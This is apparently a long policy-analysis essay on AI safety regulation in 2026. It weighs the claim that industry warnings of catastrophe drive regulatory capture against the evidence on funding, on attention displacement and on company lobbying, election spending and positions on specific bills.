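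The proposed power to cap recursive self-improvement is difficult to explain by incidents. Newsom's order asked for advice on at least four other subjects: evaluators inside the laboratories, independent checks of safety documents, kill switches, and a broader duty to report incidents. The recommendations he released on 18 November added the power to cap, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported. No accident had involved a model building its successor without human help, but researchers and company leaders had been warning about it, and their warnings are the most likely reason for the proposal. Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would similarly add disclosure and audits for such research, according to Lau and colleagues.

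Neither proposal was law by early December. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The warnings helped put catastrophe on the agenda in Washington, but no bill got out of committee.

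Sacks's claim about the states goes further than this record supports. *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026) cites a count of more than 600 AI bills in 47 states, up 24% from the year before. That implies roughly 480 bills the previous year, long before the September panic. Such counts include bills on topics from deepfakes to hiring software, and Anthropic can't be principally responsible for most of them. It more plausibly had some influence on the few frontier safety laws it supported.

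### The government that was not persuaded

Whether a warning changes policy depends heavily on who holds office when it arrives. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, so the reporting rule for large models lasted less than fifteen months. In September 2026 he also dismissed the new warnings. He said existing authority over technology companies was adequate, which suggested he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The same essays and hacking incidents led to an executive order in California and a charge of "hoax" from the White House.

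Trump's reasoning also conflicts with the capture charge. According to WLRN, he asked when leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks alleges that regulation would secure the leaders' position, but the same rule can't do that and also bankrupt them, though it could conceivably ruin some companies and protect others.

Even this administration made some concession when Trump signed the voluntary September accord, under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. He still encourages the industry to regulate itself, so the warnings led to a promise from companies but no legal duty.

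### Who pays for safety advocacy

Philanthropists pay for much of the research and campaigning behind the warnings. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites the more than $600 million received by the Future of Life Institute as a sign of the subject's growing place in policy. The paper dates the money to 2024, when Politico reported it, but Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it in 2021. Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy is the other major source. Leading the Future, an election fund backed by a16z and OpenAI's president, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. That is less than Buterin's gift, but the fund can spend it on election campaigns, which American charities cannot fund.

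Biden's order provides the best evidence that this money has bought influence. Politico reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had played a key role in drafting the order, including its reporting requirements for large models, the part that the warnings best explain. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biological security. RAND said that officials already worried about catastrophic risk had asked for its analysis. If so, the money paid for expertise that the government wanted, and the donors influenced the order by deciding which experts would be available.

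Open Philanthropy also gave nearly $3 million to start the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for technology fellows to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A fellow who briefs a senator every week may well affect which risks the senator hears about. Politico established in October 2023 who paid the fellows and where they worked, but it did not identify a clause that a fellow had inserted at a donor's request. An office short of technical staff could benefit from having a fellow and still hear mostly one view.

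Wilcox (2026), a critic of Anthropic writing in The Blaze, objects that Moskovitz's philanthropy helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. He says the center makes grants of $50,000 to $500,000 or more to institutions and has placed fellows at newsrooms including the Guardian. He also writes that a communications firm sought interviews for Coxon the day after Coxon resigned. Both points are relevant, but Wilcox doesn't name an article that a donor changed, and a firm's seeking publicity for Coxon doesn't show that he was insincere.

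Some of this money also pays for campaigns that no leading developer could want to succeed. The Associated Press reported that a group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign in December to halt all frontier AI development. If it succeeded, Anthropic and OpenAI could not build their next models.

### The displacement argument

Critics who study AI's present harms argue that talk of catastrophe takes up so much of lawmakers' limited attention that discrimination, surveillance and fraud go unregulated. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote in *Scientific American* in 2023 that AI was already causing harm, which deserved the attention given to "end-of-humanity hype". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones diverts resources and legislative attention. A House of Lords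 committee concluded, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, that apocalyptic fears are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers.

Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, applied the argument to the events of September 2026. She told the Associated Press that existential risk had once again pushed aside present dangers, and that military AI systems "are already used to kill people". In her view, Silicon Valley is more comfortable discussing extinction than surveillance, warfare, its own hacking incidents or the environmental cost of data centres. The New Republic argued in the summer of 2026 that Amodei and Altman have a business reason to talk about utopia and doom and to skip the changes in between, such as automated office jobs, better scams and children who never learn to read.

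The argument that warnings of extinction distract from AI's present harms assumes a causal link that its supporters rarely examine. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) critiques the argument premise by premise. Every kind of attention to AI rose after ChatGPT appeared, so the paper suggests that ChatGPT caused both the investment boom and the fear of extinction. Talk of extinction could also take time from subjects unrelated to AI, or lead people to notice AI's other harms. But the paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could distract from present harms.

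The evidence for Shoker's examples is mixed. Lawmakers did not neglect the hacking incidents, which were the main evidence for several bills. Data centres received even more attention. In the week of Congress's supposed panic over extinction, the Speaker of the House was planning a vote on data centres and had no plans for a broader AI bill, Solender reported. In November voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Her complaint about warfare is stronger, since none of the bills in WLRN's survey deals with military use. That gap could have other causes, including secrecy and the Pentagon's interest in the technology.

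Kokotajlo, who fears catastrophe himself, makes almost the opposite complaint, that the companies' talk of caution reduces the pressure to prevent it. When a chief executive endorses a slowdown and invites evaluators in, a legislator may conclude that somebody is dealing with the problem. This is plausible but hard to confirm. The White House accord is a doubtful example because the Senate talks had already stalled when Trump and the executives signed it, and Senator Ted Cruz blamed the stall on a lack of bipartisan agreement. At least one congressman used the companies' statements to argue for action. Representative Greg Landsman, complaining to Solender about the Speaker's indifference, said, "Everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated."

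### What happens to people who read about extinction

The displacement argument is partly about the public, and *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports a good test of that part. Its three online experiments in 2024 included 10,800 people, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

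The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines, compared with reading none. The P values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few would look significant by chance.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change in average rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
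| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
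| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Stories about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it. They did not consistently reduce worry about immediate harms, and most of the estimated effects were slight increases. Participants in the control group and all three treatment groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

One result does fit the displacement argument. In Study 2, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after adjustment. The larger Study 3 did not reproduce this result. A rough calculation from its published figures gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −0.2 to +0.4, so any true decrease among Americans was probably small. But half the participants in Study 2 were British and Study 3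 included no Britons, so it remains possible that the effect is limited to British readers.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from this study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong, because the experiments measured opinions right after people had read five headlines, and participants could rate both bias and extinction highly without having to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more carefully treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, which leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

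### Legislative time, budgets and laws

A survey respondent can worry about many things at once, but a legislature has limited time and staff to act on them. Each bill needs staff to draft it, a committee session to amend it and time on the floor, which leaves less time for other bills. On 11 September the House had four working days left before the election. One senior Democrat told Solender that it would be "a waste" for committee staff to learn about AI in depth when a special committee could do it for them. With so little time and expertise available, warnings of catastrophe could displace work on bias in Congress even if no voter became less concerned about it.

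The few studies that measure political agendas don't directly test whether warnings of catastrophe displace other concerns. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined what American state committees on AI discussed. The committees concentrated on practical areas such as government services, jobs and health, and spent more effort on benefits than on risks. In government services, 83% discussed benefits and 58% discussed harms. If present harms got too little attention in those committees, enthusiasm for AI is a more likely cause than fear of extinction. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) covers debates about AI and work in 33 parliaments, and finds that lost jobs and income make up 53.1% of the discussion of threats. Because it leaves out debates on other subjects, it couldn't have detected whether discussion of catastrophe took time from other concerns.

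*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted articles in the Swedish media debate by whether they stressed short-term or long-term risk, and concluded that academics led the debate more than politicians did. In *Brainrot* (2026), Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences. Misinformation and discrimination were the most common safety topics, while only 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with threats to users' thinking and mental health, such as lost skills and addiction. Attention to some present harms can evidently displace attention to others. The search had no category for loss of control, so it doesn't measure how much research addresses that risk.

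Charitable funding provides little support for the displacement argument. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's group $1.33 million over three years and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded, $1.1 million over two. Both grants were larger per year than the foundation's previous grants to the same groups. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Funding for this work continued, though it might have been larger without the extinction warnings.

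The content of official acts is also mostly evidence against displacement. Biden's order covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic risk, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". Newsom signed laws on children's use of chatbots and employers' automated firing decisions in September 2026, while he was responding to the warnings, according to Mondaq. But the legislature had passed those bills before the panic began, so they can't show what it will neglect in 2027.

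Federal policy since 2025 offers a partial test of whether concern about catastrophe displaces concern about present harms, because the White House has mostly refused to treat catastrophe as a priority. If it does, present harms should have received more attention. Congress did pass the Take It Down Act in 2025, which targets intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. But a government hostile to regulation can drop both concerns together, as Trump did when he rescinded Biden's executive order, which contained both protections against discrimination and a reporting rule for large models.

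Britain provides the best evidence for the critics. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, has a large budget and works on severe risks, but the government announced that it would not focus on freedom of speech or on bias, one of the harms the critics care about most. Ministers had reasons besides warnings of catastrophe, including a wish to concentrate on national security, and other British regulators still handle discrimination. To find out whether this case is typical, researchers would have to compare the hearings, staff and enforcement budgets devoted to each kind of harm before and after a surge of warnings, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

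## What research shows about company influence on AI rules

Besides issuing public warnings, a company can influence AI rules by lobbying officials, hiring them, backing their opponents in elections or paying for research. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have tried to find out how AI companies influence rules and what they gain from it.

### What people in AI policy have seen

Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts what the industry wanted from American rules on general-purpose AI and how it was trying to influence them. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. All spoke anonymously, and the researchers did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose models at the time.

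The researchers showed each interviewee a table of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. It means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider before anyone drafts a rule. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners with officials, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9. The status that officials give to AI executives and influence over the media each came up in seven.

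Some of the agenda-setting relies on familiar lobbying arguments, such as the claim that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China. Less obviously, companies hold workshops for officials on what the main risks are, and they publish voluntary safety policies that legislators then use as a starting point. An AI ethics researcher thought that the attention to generated text and images allowed police and military uses to be ignored. The former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details because they have more of the facts, so an official who agrees to argue on those terms has mostly lost already.

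Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. This resembles Carpenter and Moss's standard, except that it doesn't require intent. The interviewees had no common view of the public interest and named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

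Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies, and duties that apply to businesses using a model but not to its developer. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One reasoned that AI developers hadn't yet turned their products into successful businesses, so they had little to protect. That may have been true in early 2024, but Anthropic's revenue is now running at tens of billions of dollars a year. The other thought that regulatory barriers don't matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, which is close to Amodei's argument about computing power.

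The former staffer gave the best description of how a large company might gain from a rule. The company asks for a law that requires what it already does, so it spends little extra on compliance while its competitors have to spend money to meet the requirement. This is Salop and Scheffman's idea of raising rivals' costs, and it works even if the law is too weak to make anyone safer.

Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues warn against claiming that it has while the debate continues. They also question the sincerity of some companies that make the accusation, including a16z.

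The researchers did not choose the interviewees at random, and showing them a list of mechanisms probably prompted them to mention more mechanisms. The counts therefore measure what a small group of experts considered important, which may differ from what companies did most. The study also covers only harmful influence by companies, so it leaves out the part that RAND, where Wei was a fellow, played in drafting Biden's executive order.

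### A count from news reports

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to list all the ways companies capture AI rules and to count how often they appear in the news. Seven experts drew up the list through weekly discussions of news articles over ten months, using earlier research on other industries. It has 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate.

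They then applied the list to 100 articles. They picked 25 at random from a set that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters articles from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025. Two people read each article separately and marked the mechanisms they saw. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35. They settled the disagreements by discussion and dropped any label that either still thought lacked evidence.

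The analysis found 249 instances of a capture mechanism, and only 11 articles had none. But the count depends heavily on who picked the articles. Those from the private forum average 3.2 instances each, compared with 2.3 for the Reuters articles. Lobbying appears in 40% of the forum's articles and 3% of the Reuters ones. The Reuters figures are the better guide to ordinary news coverage, but coverage is only a rough measure of how often something happens, since much lobbying is never reported.

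*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, the AI Accountability Lab's summary of its paper, calls the 249 instances "cases fitting capture patterns". Few of them would qualify as capture on Carpenter and Moss's definition. The second most common category, after attempts to influence public debate, was evasion of the law, which includes ignoring or misreading rules on privacy, copyright, competition and labour. A company that trains a model on pirated books may be breaking the law, but that doesn't mean it has influenced the law or the people who enforce it. The list also has an entry called "playing victim" for companies that publicly complain about unfair rules, though it would be hard to tell which complaints were justified.

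Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show whether any mechanism affected a rule. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but a descriptive count is limited support for that recommendation.

Their record of how people justified the industry's position is more useful for this dispute. They found such justifications in 49 articles. The most common, in 16% of all articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15%, followed by national interest and then competitiveness, in 12%. All four are arguments for fewer or lighter rules. In eight articles, the competitiveness argument appeared alongside a government repeating the industry's view.

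The comparison with tobacco, drugs and oil comes from earlier studies of those industries. Tobacco companies manipulated information, used pre-emption against stricter local rules, and proposed alternatives to policies they disliked. Drug companies hired staff from the agencies that approve medicines, and funded think tanks and patient groups. Oil companies sponsored university research, sat on academic boards and advised on courses. AI companies do many similar things, but Birhane and colleagues did not measure how similar the industries are. Many law-abiding industries also lobby and sponsor research.

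The evidence about tobacco also differs in kind, because lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of internal pages. These include a 1969 memo from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson with the line "Doubt is our product", which is strong evidence of intent. News articles about AI companies rarely contain anything comparable.

### Lobbying budgets

American companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, compiled the reports of six large technology companies for April to June 2026. The figure for a16z is from the third quarter of 2025, when its quarterly spending first passed $1 million, according to TipRanks, citing Axios.

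| Company | Quarter | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | April to June 2026 | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | April to June 2026 | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | April to June 2026 | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | April to June 2026 | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | April to June 2026 | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | April to June 2026 | $1.2 million |
| a16z | July to September 2025 | More than $1 million |

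Meta and Alphabet together spent about three and a half times as much on lobbying as Anthropic and OpenAI, but the two AI developers are catching up. They had already set records in the first quarter, when Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

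The six companies on Issue One's list employed a total of 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, according to Fortune (2026), or more than one for every two members of Congress. Companies across the economy now lobby on AI too. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025.

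The company totals cover lobbying of every kind, including much that has nothing to do with AI safety. Meta, Google and the other largest companies also lobby on content moderation, digital taxes, trade and privacy, as Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) pointed out. The reports list the subjects of the lobbying but not the company's position. They also leave out lobbying of state governments, where most of the new AI laws have come from.

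Export controls show why lobbying totals can mislead. Nvidia spent $4.9 million on lobbying in 2025, seven times as much as the year before, and the White House reversed its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, presents the reversal as one of the rewards for big spenders. Nvidia wanted to sell those chips, but the sequence of events doesn't show that its lobbying changed the decision. Anthropic also lobbied on export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and Amodei wants to restrict China's chip supply. Adding the two companies' budgets together therefore combines money spent on opposite sides.

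### Election money

AI companies and investors have committed far more money to elections than they report spending on lobbyists. Leading the Future, an election fund backed by a16z and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, announced in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million in 2025. It supports candidates in both parties who prefer a single national approach to AI over a collection of state laws. Meta separately set aside $65 million to elect state officials friendly to AI, according to New York Times reporting cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

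Public First Action, led by two former members of Congress, one from each party, backs candidates who want safeguards on AI. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving the group $20 million. The two sides' early commitments total $190 million for lighter state regulation and $20 million for safeguards. This ratio of more than nine to one is only a rough guide, because donors may have given more later and the groups may not spend everything they were promised. On the lighter-regulation side, Leading the Future is a super PAC, an election fund that can raise unlimited sums but must name its donors. Public First Action is a nonprofit that can generally keep its donors' names private.

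The aims of these groups are some evidence of how their donors want to change policy. The money from a16z and Meta mostly goes toward opposing state rules that could apply to them or to companies they invest in. Brockman gave the money himself, so his gift is harder to connect with OpenAI, which has publicly supported some regulation. Anthropic could be a Baptist or a bootlegger in Yandle's sense, and we can't determine which from the size of its gift.

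Campaign money may also influence politicians who never receive any. One of Wei's interviewees said that when a16z announced in 2023 that it would support candidates who opposed "misguided" regulation, many elected officials took it as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. A member of Congress who expects expensive attack ads might drop a bill before anyone has paid for them. This is plausible, but it rests on one anonymous account, and bills that were never introduced would be hard to identify.

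### Moving between government and industry

The revolving door is the movement of people between government and the industries it regulates. Two of Wei's interviewees thought it wasn't yet a major problem in AI, while others expected it to grow once rules were in force, because the people who wrote the first rules would be the most useful to hire. One interviewee compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when most credible experts had ties to the industry.

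Two interviewees independently brought up Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. He took a stake in the start-up Mistral, advised it, and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Another interviewee mentioned a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. The aide became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

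The Microsoft case is evidence of access at most, and an extra seat at a forum may have had other causes. The French case involved a specific request that would have benefited a specific company, Mistral. But Mistral was a challenger to the American leaders and was trying to escape a rule, whereas the usual accusation is that leading companies want rules that keep challengers out.

Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent cases of the revolving door in their 100 articles. Six were in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four, a public official held a stake in a company while in office. Their definition includes moves in both directions, so it would also cover an investor such as Sacks who becomes a White House adviser.

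Hiring a former official is not in itself evidence of a corrupt bargain. Governments need people who understand AI, and most of those people have worked in the industry. A study would be more convincing if it compared the decisions of officials who later joined AI companies with those of colleagues who did not, but none of the studies here does that.

The former staffer also told Wei about a less visible form of the same problem, in which companies help pay for technical experts in congressional offices that can't afford their own. The staffer thought these experts sometimes made an office less likely to pursue the most extreme forms of regulation. That could mean that the companies bought weaker rules, or that the experts kept an office from writing unworkable ones.

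### The evidence that reaches regulators

US federal agencies usually have to invite and consider written public comments on the rules they propose. One theory of capture is that companies overwhelm agencies with technical material that nobody else can match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this theory by studying the sources that people cite.

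The researchers gathered comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI issued by ten federal agencies. They removed duplicates, attachments and files under two pages, which left 2,664 comments, 709 of them from businesses. Most of the short comments they removed came from individuals, so the study mainly describes organisations and unusually thorough citizens. They used a language model to identify citations and checked its output against about a hundred comments they had marked by hand.

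For comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. Trade associations cited 1.7 times as many and universities 2.4 times as many, with government bodies and civil society groups in between. Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources at about three times the rate of the companies they often represent. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies give their own views and leave the legal arguments to their associations.

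These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with published research, but they don't rule out companies having an information advantage. A developer might describe an unpublished safety test that only it could have run, and this wouldn't be counted as a citation. An official might give that test more weight than ten journal articles, and would be less able to check it.

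Commenters of all kinds cite themselves. Of the 779 commenters the researchers checked for self-citations, more than half cited themselves at least once, but 38 produced 55% of all the self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations, which suggests that frequent self-citation is a habit of particular organisations more than of industry. In the paper's analysis of research articles, 40% of the works that universities cited were their own, against 16% for businesses. However, 64% of businesses' self-citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, against 38.5% for universities.

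Tran and colleagues didn't measure whether the comments influenced anyone, since many of the proposals hadn't led to a rule. The earlier research they describe is mixed. Some studies found that businesses have more influence on final rules than other commenters do. A study of 854 federal rules found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies may cite a comment largely to protect a rule in court, so even a reply to a company's comment is weak evidence that the company got what it wanted.

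Companies can also influence research before anyone cites it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined a 2024 proposal by 17 researchers for AI policy based on science and evidence. The proposal didn't disclose that five of the 17 had links to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies that future rules might affect. These links should have been disclosed, but they don't show that the proposal was wrong or that it would have been different without those five researchers.

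Industry may have a greater advantage in Congress, where witnesses speak by invitation. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 for the dominant assumptions about AI, looking particularly for industry's view of the public interest and familiar ideas of technological progress. A close reading like this can identify assumptions that the senators shared with the industry, but it is harder to establish whether they got them from the industry.

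### Safety work as an argument against rules

Sacks accuses companies of using safety to obtain regulation, whereas Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use safety to avoid it. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 that people who dislike a law can either try to change it, for example by lobbying, or avoid it. File-sharing programs were partly a way to avoid copyright law.

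Yew and Judge apply this to methods that companies present as protective. A company can encrypt personal data before sharing it, and argue that privacy law no longer applies because the data doesn't identify anyone. In 2018 Google and Mastercard agreed to match encrypted records so Google could tell whether people who saw an advertisement later bought something in a shop. The encryption protected the underlying records from the other company, but it also let Google learn more about how its advertising affected people, which many of them might have wanted a privacy law to prevent.

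The argument about changing the law is more relevant to catastrophic risk. AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities and promise to add safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability. They describe the tests as rigorous when they explain these promises, but sometimes describe the same science as immature when legislators propose binding rules. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science of evaluating AI risks was "nascent". In his 2024 letter on California's SB 1047, Amodei called this immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

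Yew and Judge see a loop in which companies cite their tests as evidence that voluntary promises are enough, but also argue that a law would be premature because the tests are still immature. More research then makes the tests look more respectable without making them compulsory.

The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can sensibly use an imperfect test as one input to its own decisions and still object to a law that would fix the test in place for years. But if the tests are too weak to support a law, they are also a weak reason to trust the companies' promises. Immature science is a much better argument against a detailed rule than against any rule at all, because a legislator could require companies to test their models and publish the results while leaving the choice of test open to revision.

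The paper's closest match between a company's request and a law concerns open-source software. In 2021 Google asked the EU to make clear that the AI Act would not cover open-source software, arguing that it was vital to innovation. The final Act exempts many open-source systems, though not those in high-risk uses or those covered by certain bans and transparency duties. In the same response, Google asked for privacy-protecting methods to take priority over some of the Act's requirements on access to training data, but the Act contains no explicit exemption of that kind. A researcher who looked at only one of these requests could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate Google's influence.

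Yew and Judge make a conceptual argument with selected examples, and they mostly describe what a safety method *can* do for a company. They don't claim that the safety methods fail or that companies adopted them for bad reasons. Their paper is therefore useful for deciding what to look for in a company's statements, but not for estimating how often safety research has weakened a rule.

### Access, changed text and intent

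Much of the research covers an early stage of influence, in which companies gain access to officials and make their case. This evidence falls well short of what Carpenter and Moss's test requires.

| Source | Access to officials | Change in a rule's text | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Experts' accounts | A few examples, with no comparison of drafts | Experts' opinions about motives |
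| Birhane and colleagues | News reports | No test | No test |
| Yew and Judge | Companies' written requests | One exemption that partly matches a request | Requests quoted, motives left open |
| Tran and colleagues | Public comments | No measurement | No measurement |
| Federal lobbying reports | Spending, lobbyists and subjects | None | Subjects without positions |

The open-source exemption is the only entry that connects a company's written request with the words of a law, but it doesn't meet the standard for capture. Nonprofit developers also wanted such an exemption, so the EU might have granted it without Google. The exemption may also have served the public, since open-source software lets universities and small companies build on work they couldn't afford to repeat. To prove capture, a researcher would have to show that the exemption left people worse protected for no good reason,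 and that Google's pressure was an appreciable part of the cause.

Companies' written requests for exemptions show that they intended to get them. To establish intent, Carpenter and Moss also require evidence that the company meant to move policy away from the public interest and towards its own. Companies nearly always argue that the two interests coincide, and some of their executives presumably believe it. None of these studies draws on internal documents that would settle the question for any AI company.

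This doesn't rule out company influence. Agenda-setting, which Wei's interviewees named most often, keeps some proposals from ever being written, so a standard that relies on changes in a bill's text will tend to miss it. A researcher could instead look for proposals that officials considered before a series of meetings with companies and abandoned afterwards, but would need access to calendars, internal emails and people willing to explain them.

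### Entry barriers or weaker rules

The evidence points more towards corrosive capture than entry barriers. Most of Wei's interviewees worried about weak rules, the common justifications in the news favour deregulation, and the largest known election commitments go to opponents of state AI laws. Yew and Judge describe how safety work can be used to help argue against binding law.

Some of this imbalance comes from what the researchers set out to find. Birhane's list of mechanisms includes playing down risks but not exaggerating them to obtain a rule, so Sacks's accusation has no obvious place in it. The articles in the study also end in March 2025, before California passed SB 53 and Sacks made his accusation. Yew and Judge were looking for ways to avoid regulation, which helps explain why they found some. Wei's study is the fairest test because the researchers asked open-ended questions about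 what companies wanted, and entry barriers still came up in only three interviews. But 17 interviews from early 2024 can't show what companies have done since.

The two kinds of capture can also occur in the same law. Suppose a leading developer already spends $20 million a year on safety tests, and legislators are considering a rule that would cost it $50 million. It persuades them to require only the tests it already runs. Weakening the rule this way is corrosive capture if the stronger version was worth having. The law also creates a barrier to entry, because a smaller rival that had been spending $2 million must now spend another $18 million. Critics of weak regulation and critics of excessive regulation would both be partly right about this hypothetical law.

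Total company spending on lobbying and elections doesn't show whether the money went toward a weaker rule, a barrier to competitors or a sensible correction. For any particular law, the better evidence is what each company asked legislators to add or remove, and what the legislators then did.

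## What the companies did when specific laws were proposed

Anyone can compare the many letters, testimonies and endorsements that AI companies publish with the bills themselves. The companies don't publish their internal papers on lobbying, but this comparison gives a partial test of their intent. A company that wants barriers to entry should support binding rules that burden its rivals more than itself, and show little enthusiasm for exempting small companies. If it wants freedom from regulation instead, it should oppose binding rules or try to weaken them, even when they would hurt its rivals more.

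A company could also act in a way that fits neither prediction, such as supporting a costly rule that applies mainly to itself and spares smaller competitors. That would be evidence against the capture charge, though the company might be protecting its reputation rather than the public.

A company's endorsement is stronger evidence when it comes early, for a rule that would force the company to change and that most of its industry opposes. A company risks very little by endorsing a bill that has already passed or a rule it already follows. Requests for amendments are also useful evidence, because they show which clauses the company objected to.

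### A licence in Washington, lighter duties in Brussels

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, prepared for a May 2023 hearing, Altman (2023) proposed that the government consider licensing or registration for anyone developing or releasing a model above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Developers would test these models internally and externally before release and publish the results. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reported that, in his spoken answers, Altman called for a new agency that could grant and revoke licences. According to the law firm Pillsbury, senators from both parties supported a federal AI agency. AIwire (2023) reported that the proposal drew both applause and disdain outside the hearing.

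OpenAI's proposal for an agency to license models above a capability threshold is the closest any leading company has come to asking for the barrier that critics describe. Altman said at the hearing that a new law shouldn't hold back smaller companies or open-source work, and the threshold would exempt most of them. But a start-up would need a licence just when its models became good enough to compete with OpenAI's. Congress did not create the agency, so it never became clear what rules OpenAI would have wanted.

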